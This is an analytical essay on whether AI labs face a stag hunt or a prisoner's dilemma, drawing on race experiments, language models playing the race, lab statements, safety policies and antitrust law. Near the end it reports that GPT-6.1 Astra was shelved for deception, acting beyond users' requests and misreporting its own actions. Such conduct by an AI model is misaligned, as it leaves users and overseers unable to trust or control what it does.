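| 0.9 | 2 | −1 | 11% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 2 | −0.5 | 20% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 3.57 | −1.86 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.875 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 35% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 58% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2 | −8 | 80% | 0% |

The game with a b* of 20% is a rescaled version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, a player needs only 20% trust to cooperate, but little more than half the participants did. Some of the other figures come from only 20 people.

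By the fifteenth game, lowering the required belief, b*, by 10 percentage points raised cooperation by about 11 points if b* was already below 50%. Above 50%, changes in b* had no clear effect, and people cooperated about as rarely as in a prisoner's dilemma played once. A policy that lowers b* from 40% to 10% may therefore raise cooperation a lot, while an equal reduction from 90% to 60% may have very little effect.

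People were often more trusting in the simpler stag hunts, where most still hunted the stag with b* between 67% and 69%. So b* is better for comparing versions of one game than for predicting how often people will cooperate in a new one.

Experiments with a known last round only partly agree with backward induction. People often cooperate early, and cooperation collapses near the end. Most of the evidence suggests that experienced players behave differently when they don't know which round is the last. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette report one experiment on contributions to a shared fund that found no more cooperation when the last round was unknown.

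### A race between two imaginary AI companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the problem AI labs face. Its final analysis covers 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person ran a company in a technology race and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in each round, whatever the rival did.

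The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front then won 100 points, worth £2, or the two shared the prize if they were level. A winner that had made unsafe choices risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race, but the loser faced no such risk. For a winner that had always been unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. The risk was half as high for a winner that had been unsafe half the time.

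The required beliefs in the next table follow from the paper's expected payoffs for always playing safe (holding back) and always playing unsafe (racing). The last column gives the average share of unsafe choices after the first round.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | b* | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
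| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered before collecting data. They expected less unsafe play at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. At 90%, a player needed almost no trust to prefer always playing safe to always playing unsafe, yet more than half of all choices were unsafe. The researchers also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play, but these attitudes didn't predict it.

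Unsafe play was significantly more common in the 10% version, although one figure caption in the paper reverses the direction. The researchers added this version after seeing how people behaved in the other two, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a planned one. The three versions also ran at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% version but 23% in the 60% version. The differences between versions were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

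The best-known findings are exploratory too. Players had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just chosen it. Those whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is less robust, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe.

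The estimated effect of the rival's last move also shrank by more than half, and narrowly missed significance, when the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Part of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect differences between pairs. The paper warns against treating these associations as the effect of one move on the next.

### Why the required belief didn't predict the race

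Inexperience may be one reason, since each participant ran only one race. Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that δ had little effect in people's first repeated game. This weakens the hope that labs will respond sensibly to the payoffs of a race to superintelligence, since they may get only one attempt. They have more practice at releasing ordinary products, where restraint is less demanding.

The calculation of b* also leaves out some tempting strategies. A player whose rival always plays safe can win the race by half a step by making one unsafe choice in the first round and then copying the rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, the winner's risk of a setback is 10%, and the expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for always playing safe. A lab might gain more from one early shortcut than from racing throughout, and its rivals might find a single shortcut harder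 to detect.

But even with these additional strategies, the theory predicts different behaviour in the 60% and 90% versions, whereas participants behaved the same way in both. With four strategies available, including two that copy the rival, the researchers found that the 60% version still favours an unsafe start. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. A model of players who imitate successful strategies implies almost universal unsafe play at 60% and almost none at 90%.

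### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race, each in 60 company roles. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
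| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns and found humans in all of them, while most of the models were concentrated in a few.

Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in almost every round at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% unsafe play at 10% risk to 72% at 60% and 54% at 90%. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to the level of risk.

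The wording of the instructions could matter more than the payoffs. Pham and colleagues told some AI models how the executive in charge felt about risk, on a six-level scale from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to unsafe play.

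It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. The main test of understanding covered only Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and got the expected payoffs right only 17%. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested.

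These results can't show how an AI lab's managers would behave. They are more relevant to a lab that asks a model for advice on strategy, because a small change in how the lab describes itself might change the advice.

### From volunteers to companies

Role-play exercises replace fixed payoffs with detailed scenarios. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible futures for AI. They describe AI races as destabilising and saw players reach international agreements that were hard to make robust. Players can bargain and respond to crises, which most laboratory games don't allow. But the organisers write the rules and decide how events unfold, so the results partly reflect their own view of the world. And without fixed payoffs, nobody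 can calculate how much trust the players needed.

None of the laboratory experiments includes a board or an investor. Suppose a lab needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back. If its chief executive puts the chance at 75% and its largest investor puts it at 50%, the decision depends on who has the final say. Companies also have staff to calculate payoffs and months to question a rival, so they may make fewer mistakes than volunteers with two minutes for each choice. But they may find it harder to change course once they have hired people and bought computers for a race.

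The AI-race experiment also leaves out the shared disaster in models such as RAND's, since a setback never hurts the loser. It therefore doesn't show whether people would be more careful if their choices could harm everybody, or would neglect harm that falls mostly on others.

Participants in the AI race game could earn a bonus of at most £5, and it is hard to say how their behaviour would change if the stakes were larger. If the explanation based on the cost of mistakes is right, higher stakes would make labs follow their beliefs more closely. Labs that trusted their rivals enough would then hold back more reliably, but those with slightly too little trust would be more likely to race.

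## What AI labs have said and promised about holding back together

In a stag hunt, a lab would rather share restraint with its rivals than win alone, so R is higher than T. Leaders of several labs have said publicly that they would welcome a joint slowdown, which sounds like this preference. But a lab that wants its rivals to slow down has a reason to say this in any of the games, so the statements alone are weak evidence. Still, they compare different outcomes, and some narrow down the payoffs more than others.

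### Two answers at Davos

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in work on bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer, which began "I think so." He added that he had always dreamed of labs collaborating scientifically as AGI came near. On a panel with Amodei, covered in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace than he was predicting might be good, and Amodei said, "I would prefer that."

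Both men compared a world where everyone slows down with the present one, where everyone races. If they were sincere, they put R above P, which rules out a deadlock. But R is above P in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. To tell those two games apart, Chang would have had to ask whether DeepMind would carry on in secret if it were certain that every rival had stopped and that nobody would find out. Few executives would admit that they would carry on, and even an honest one might not know.

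Amodei's doubts were about enforcement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, he wrote that if companies in democratic countries all stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he couldn't see how to persuade them otherwise. But he said at Davos that if China couldn't buy advanced chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out. He apparently puts b high for DeepMind and close to zero for China. A lab that needs both to hold back will race if it distrusts either one.

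### Anthropic's conditional pledge

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a post about AI systems that improve themselves. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as favouring the creation of "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models, and reports that it promised research on how labs could verify that others had stopped. This wording is less drastic than SiliconANGLE's headline, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

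*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) singles out a pledge in the same post. Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Unlike the answers at Davos, the pledge concerns the lab's best response to restraint by others, and it is the closest any lab has come to saying that its R is above its T.

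The verification condition weakens the inference. A system that let Anthropic check its rivals would also let them check Anthropic, so Anthropic could expect them to find out and respond if it cheated. A lab in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would make the same pledge if it cared enough about the future. The pledge therefore shows, at most, that Anthropic would rather hold back along with its rivals than race and get caught.

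Anthropic was clearer about holding back alone. It wrote that a unilateral pause would only change who was in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. On that view, racing when everyone else races (P) is better than holding back alone (S), which is true in a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock.

### The employees' statement

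*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy of the signatory list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By mid-September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, there were 1,386. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

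In the open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down now, so their request was more modest than the headlines suggested. They made it because the world may need to buy time, and because they said every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

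Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' situation as the classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would also gain by racing while the others held back, which the signatories did not claim.

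Some of them seem to believe the opposite. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Someone who expects an uncontrolled race to kill the winner too has little to gain by winning, so for that person T is far below R. But a lab's payoffs depend on the people who set its pace, and Gao isn't one of those people at OpenAI.

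OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that pacing was "in everyone's interest". OpenAI's own statement, which Mowshowitz also reproduces, said the need to pace would come "at some point in the future", a position a lab can sincerely support while believing that it should race today.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

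Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. The second step requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thus promised the step that Anthropic could take alone with little sacrifice, and made the steps that require more sacrifice depend on others. Labs in a stag hunt would divide their commitments this way, but so would labs that were in a prisoner's dilemma and hoped for regulation.

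In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still wants to slow it down. In June his company had said that it would be good to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if a pause is worth preparing for but not worth starting now. They also show that a lab can have different payoffs for different kinds of restraint. Amodei may rank joint pacing above joint racing, and a joint halt below both.

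He added that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, it would stop. He attached no condition about rivals. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would then hold back even if it were certain that everyone else would race, which would put S above P. In the RAND model, S can never be above P, because a side that joins a race adds nothing to the danger. Amodei might reply that a lab does add to the danger, or that it shouldn't take part in a catastrophe it can't prevent. Under the second reply, S would depend partly on conscience.

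*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival labs supported the September essay. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that pacing was worthwhile despite its significant drawbacks. Days earlier, OpenAI had said it would work with other frontier labs with or without government support. Hassabis thought the details needed work but the direction was right, and he had already proposed an industry-funded standards body to test new models.

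Musk had earlier suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two before release, because they have the expertise and "an incentive to keep the others honest". These reviews would give each lab better evidence about its rivals. But a reviewer also gains if a rival's launch is delayed, so it would have an incentive to report faults that don't exist.

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he both expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The hope is about payoffs, while the expectation is about b and is rarer for a lab's chief scientist to publish. If rivals believe he has good grounds for the expectation, they have a reason to raise their own b.

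### The labs that declined

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every lab already has an incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces significant liability, and can do so on its own. In the models' notation, he thinks S is at least as high as P for any precaution worth taking. A lab then loses nothing by being careful alone, so it doesn't need to trust the others. This could be true of faulty products, for which customers can sue. It is less convincing for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, because a lab has less reason to fear damages it could not pay.

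Jensen Huang of Nvidia also objected, arguing that market forces already make companies pace themselves. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so it earns more when they race. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Rivals may learn more from a refusal like Zuckerberg's than from a promise. A lab that intends to race does better if the others hold back, so it has a reason to hide its intention. Zuckerberg gave up that advantage. He may have been addressing another audience, such as investors or President Trump, who blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Still, rivals have little reason to suspect him of secretly planning to slow down.

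One refusal can matter more than several endorsements. Suppose five labs must all hold back, and one of them is certain that three of its rivals will but sees only a 20% chance that Meta will. Its confidence that all four will hold back is also 20%, far below the 67% it needs for holding back to be worthwhile with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 1. The endorsements help only if Meta is too far behind to matter during the slowdown, or if a government compels it to join.

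### Written commitments that depend on rivals

Labs have also put conditions about their rivals into their published policies. These conditions are better evidence than remarks on a panel because a company's lawyers and managers have agreed on the wording and employees can cite it later, although the company can still revise its policy.

The most generous clause is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This resembles a low-enmity race in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a team hardly minds who wins as long as the winner is careful. The clause does not restrain OpenAI if the leading rival is reckless, and OpenAI decides which rivals qualify.

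Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. This is a cautious form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game, with a delay for checking and only partial retaliation.

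Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Later versions let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed the same danger threshold without them. The February 2026 revision went further, saying Anthropic would delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant, but could carry on if a rival were level or ahead. As the leader, Anthropic could hold back without trusting its rivals, like the leading state in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The policy restrains Anthropic least in a close race, where Aschenbrenner thinks the danger is greatest.

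Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its precautions might protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones, and that its own adoption of them "may depend" on whether others did. This policy is the closest of the four to a stag hunt. DeepMind would be free to drop the precautions if a rival raced. The wording suggests that it would hold back if the others did, but doesn't oblige it to.

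The last three policies let a lab respond to a racing rival by becoming less careful. That can help cooperation, because a lab that can respond loses less by being careful first, and a rival gains less by cutting corners. It can also start a race by mistake, since each lab judges for itself whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough. A lab with a 10% chance of misjudging each of a careful rival's releases would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm in eight releases. OpenAI's promise to check first and announce the change gives the rival a chance to correct the error.

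### Whether a slowdown would protect incumbents

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow think the companies' financial interests explain this enthusiasm more simply. He doubts that the largest AI companies can ever be profitable, and maintains in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) that they lose money on every new customer, and more with each generation of models. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products. They're scared of their competition* (Doctorow, 2026), he adds that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China.

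Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same charge against Amodei in particular and says the likely outcome is regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to suit itself.

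If this reading is right, the labs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each lab gets 6 if both hold back, but only 1 if both race, because spending on computers uses up its revenue. A lab that races while its rival holds back to save money takes the rival's customers and gets 8, leaving the rival with 0. Each lab then sincerely wants everyone to slow down, but refuses to go first and would cheat on a voluntary agreement, so it would ask the government to enforce one. Members of a cartel face the same problem. An executive who feared a disaster but didn't trust rival labs to hold back would also ask for government enforcement.

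Amodei has answered the charge by writing that Anthropic has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead at many points. Anthropic also accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them. Whom a proposal would bind matters more than the motive behind it, and Amodei's proposals fall mainly on companies at the frontier. A slowdown that bound only those companies would let smaller ones catch up rather than protect the leaders from competition. Doctorow's explanation works better for rules that also keep out newcomers, foreign labs or freely available models.

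In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is real but insists that his moral views and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's IPO. He also objects to comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks obey their supervisors for fear of serious penalties.

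The objection about penalties is strong, since evidence of cheating deters nobody unless cheating has consequences. But the claim that self-interest can never favour restraint goes too far. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about profit still limit their pace if the hazard is high enough, because a disaster would end their profits. Karpf is right about lower hazards, which a firm could find worth risking even if the public found them unacceptable.

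### What competition law allows

Antitrust law might prevent labs from cooperating even if they wanted to. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing benefits against harms. But if an agreement fixes prices or limits output, they ordinarily condemn it without considering any justification. Felstead warns that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products looks like a limit on output.

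He tests this on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause their work on similar models until the problem is under control. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves:

| Arrangement | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
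| Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | More defensible, but still works like a joint restraint |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement | High, because a court may condemn it without weighing its benefits |

The law therefore most readily allows the arrangement that needs the most trust. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties would reduce the trust a lab needs or give it better evidence about its rivals, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

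Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what the federal government decides.

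Legal risk also changes the game. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 1, suppose each lab expects lawsuits to lower its payoff by 1 if both hold back under an agreement. R falls to 9, and the confidence a lab needs that its rival will hold back rises from 67% to 80%. If the expected loss is 2, the lab would have to be certain. An expected loss between 2 and 5 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, and one above 5 turns it into a deadlock.

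Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which forms of safety coordination are legal, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A March 2026 Lawfare article proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Both agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. A law requiring labs to stop at specified danger thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because labs that obeyed it would not be conspiring, but Felstead sees no sign that one is imminent. He opposes a general exemption for AI labs, which could be used to hide the ordinary collusion that Doctorow suspects.

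### How far stated preferences identify the payoffs

The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that they would prefer a slower pace for everyone. If they mean it, their labs are not in a deadlock over pacing. They have said much less about whether they would race if their rivals held back, which separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. The main evidence on this question is Anthropic's pledge in June and the hint in DeepMind's framework, and both depend on what others do and how well anyone can check it.

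The labs' past inaction is just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead says this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow, which would fit a stag hunt with too little trust. But Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. If he thought so at the time, Anthropic would have declined a joint pause even if it had trusted its rivals completely.

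Even a sincere ranking of outcomes doesn't show how sure a lab must be of its rivals before it holds back. Suppose two labs both say truthfully that they would hold back if their rivals did, and both value mutual restraint (R) at 10, mutual racing (P) at 5 and holding back alone (S) at 1. If one lab values racing while its rivals hold back (T) at 9.5, it must be 89% sure that they will hold back. If the other values it at 2, 33% is enough. Their statements would distinguish them only if executives said how much revenue they would give up, for how long and with how large a lead at stake.

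## What AI labs have done, and which model it fits

A lab's actions should be better evidence of its payoffs than its statements are, because acting means giving something up. But labs race most of the time, and every model predicts racing under some conditions. Labs race in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is better for each of them whatever the others do, in a stag hunt because they trust each other too little, and in a repeated game because one of them has broken an agreement.

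Suppose an observer thinks a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt are equally likely, and expects labs to always race in a prisoner's dilemma and to race 80% of the time in a stag hunt, for lack of trust. Seeing them race raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to only 56%. Another year of racing adds little evidence, because labs stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt would keep racing too.

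### Conduct that would separate the models

Four kinds of conduct are more informative.

| Conduct | Prisoner's dilemma played once | Stag hunt | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back while rivals race | Never pays | Happens only if the lab trusted them too much | Can pay as an opening move |
| Holding back once rivals verifiably do | Never pays | Pays | Pays if the future matters enough |
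| Racing after a rival breaks an agreement | Reveals nothing, because the lab would race anyway | Pays if the lab now expects racing | Carries out the threat that sustains restraint |
| Paying to check on a rival | Never pays | Pays most when b is close to b* | Pays if it exposes cheating sooner |

The last row follows from how much a lab gains by checking what its rival will do. Suppose a lab in the stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 1 is 50% sure that its rival will hold back. Without checking, it races and expects 6.5. If it could learn the rival's choice first, it would match that choice and expect 7.5, a gain of 1. At 67% trust the gain is 1.33, but at 10% or 95% it is only 0.2, because the answer would rarely change what the lab does. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma the lab gains nothing from checking, since it races whatever it learns.

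Both models assume that holding back alone is worse than joining the race (P > S), but that may be false for a particular product. A lab might delay a faulty model to avoid losing customers, paying damages or getting hostile press coverage. It would then hold back even if it were certain that every rival was racing, so its restraint would not be evidence of trust. Interpreting an act of restraint therefore requires knowing what the lab gave up, what rivals did next and whether the lab had its own reasons to hold back.

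### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic finished its most capable model so far, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the general public. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls this unusual. Anthropic gave access only to Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies, so that its members could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

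The restriction had a real cost. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model broadly outperformed the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic announced no plans to sell the new model. Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing* adds that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and some companies that used them may have become paying customers. Anthropic also kept selling its older models.

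On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It is a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards against hacking and against questions about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Partners who already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted.

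This is the best example of a lab holding back while its rivals raced, but Anthropic delayed a release, and nothing suggests that it slowed its research. A lab that is ahead can delay a release for as long as its lead lasts without letting a rival overtake it. The restriction therefore fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a strong leader needs no trust to be careful.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to break into a hospital, the company could have faced lawsuits and lost business customers. Announcing that the model was too dangerous to sell was also good publicity for its abilities. A shortage of computing power could have made a small launch convenient, though that is speculation.

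The end of the restriction is also hard to interpret. Axios's account suggests that the safeguards had improved, which would have justified the release whatever rivals were doing. But competition would also have favored a release. Five days before the launch, Anthropic had pledged to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so. None had, so releasing Fable 5 was consistent with the pledge, and a lab in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would have released it.

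Some later limits on access were not Anthropic's choice. According to announcements listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and the company restored it for some US organisations after the government approved and lifted export controls. Counting that interruption as voluntary restraint would overestimate how willing Anthropic was to hold back.

If Anthropic's restraint was an opening move in a repeated game, its rivals did not visibly reciprocate by slowing down. By September, OpenAI was releasing models "at breakneck speed", according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

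### OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI also showed restraint that month when it confirmed, on 28 September, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked for without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

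The delay was short, as Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the meantime OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, released only weeks before the cancellation, and two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI gave up a month or two of sales from an upgrade, which could still be a lot of money because the model was due to power both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex.

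But a model that misreports what it has done is also a bad product. Suppose launching on time would have earned OpenAI an extra $200 million, with a 5% chance of an incident that cost it $10 billion. The expected cost would be $500 million, which is more than the gain, so OpenAI should delay the launch whatever Google or Anthropic do.

OpenAI had recent reason to worry about such incidents. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class-action lawsuit over a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse the breach by saying its system acted autonomously. A second incident would have been much harder to defend if internal tests had predicted it.

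The way the news came out is also evidence that the cancellation wasn't meant as a message to rivals. OpenAI confirmed it only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and a lab that wanted to reassure its competitors would probably have announced the decision itself.

Sam Altman did connect the decision to pacing a day later, saying, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so this was again a withheld release. Altman's stated reason, that OpenAI must be able to make confident safety claims, would also apply if it had no competitors.

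Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. That doesn't show that it ignored OpenAI's example, because it may have had no comparable fault to fix. A clearer test would need two labs with the same fault. If one delayed its model and the other delayed its own after confirming this, the second lab's behaviour would be hard to explain with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

### Testing each other's models and sharing warnings

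In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results that August. They relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. This is the closest AI labs have come to making sacrifices for verification, since each lab spent researchers' time on a rival's product and let a competitor publish its models' faults.

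Neither lab could learn from the tests how fast the other was developing AI. The tests covered models already on sale, but a lab cheating on a slowdown would use a model nobody outside had seen. At most, the results could raise each lab's confidence that the other met a certain standard before release. Each lab also had a selfish reason to take part, since a rival's testers may find faults its own staff have missed.

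The two companies kept competing. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety evaluations. This narrow cooperation fits Askell and colleagues' view that labs can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. It also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the stakes of each exchange are low enough that a weak threat deters cheating.

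Labs give up even less by sharing warnings. Seven companies included this in their voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* lists safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards as the topics covered. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to exchange such information.

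Labs all want to stop criminals who attack them all, so a lab may share a warning even with a rival it deeply distrusts. The exchange would be better evidence of trust if outsiders knew how often members shared warnings of the kind Ding studies, which may reveal that a lab is ahead. Members can't easily tell when another member withholds a warning, because they don't know what it has found.

### The White House accord as an assurance device

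On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

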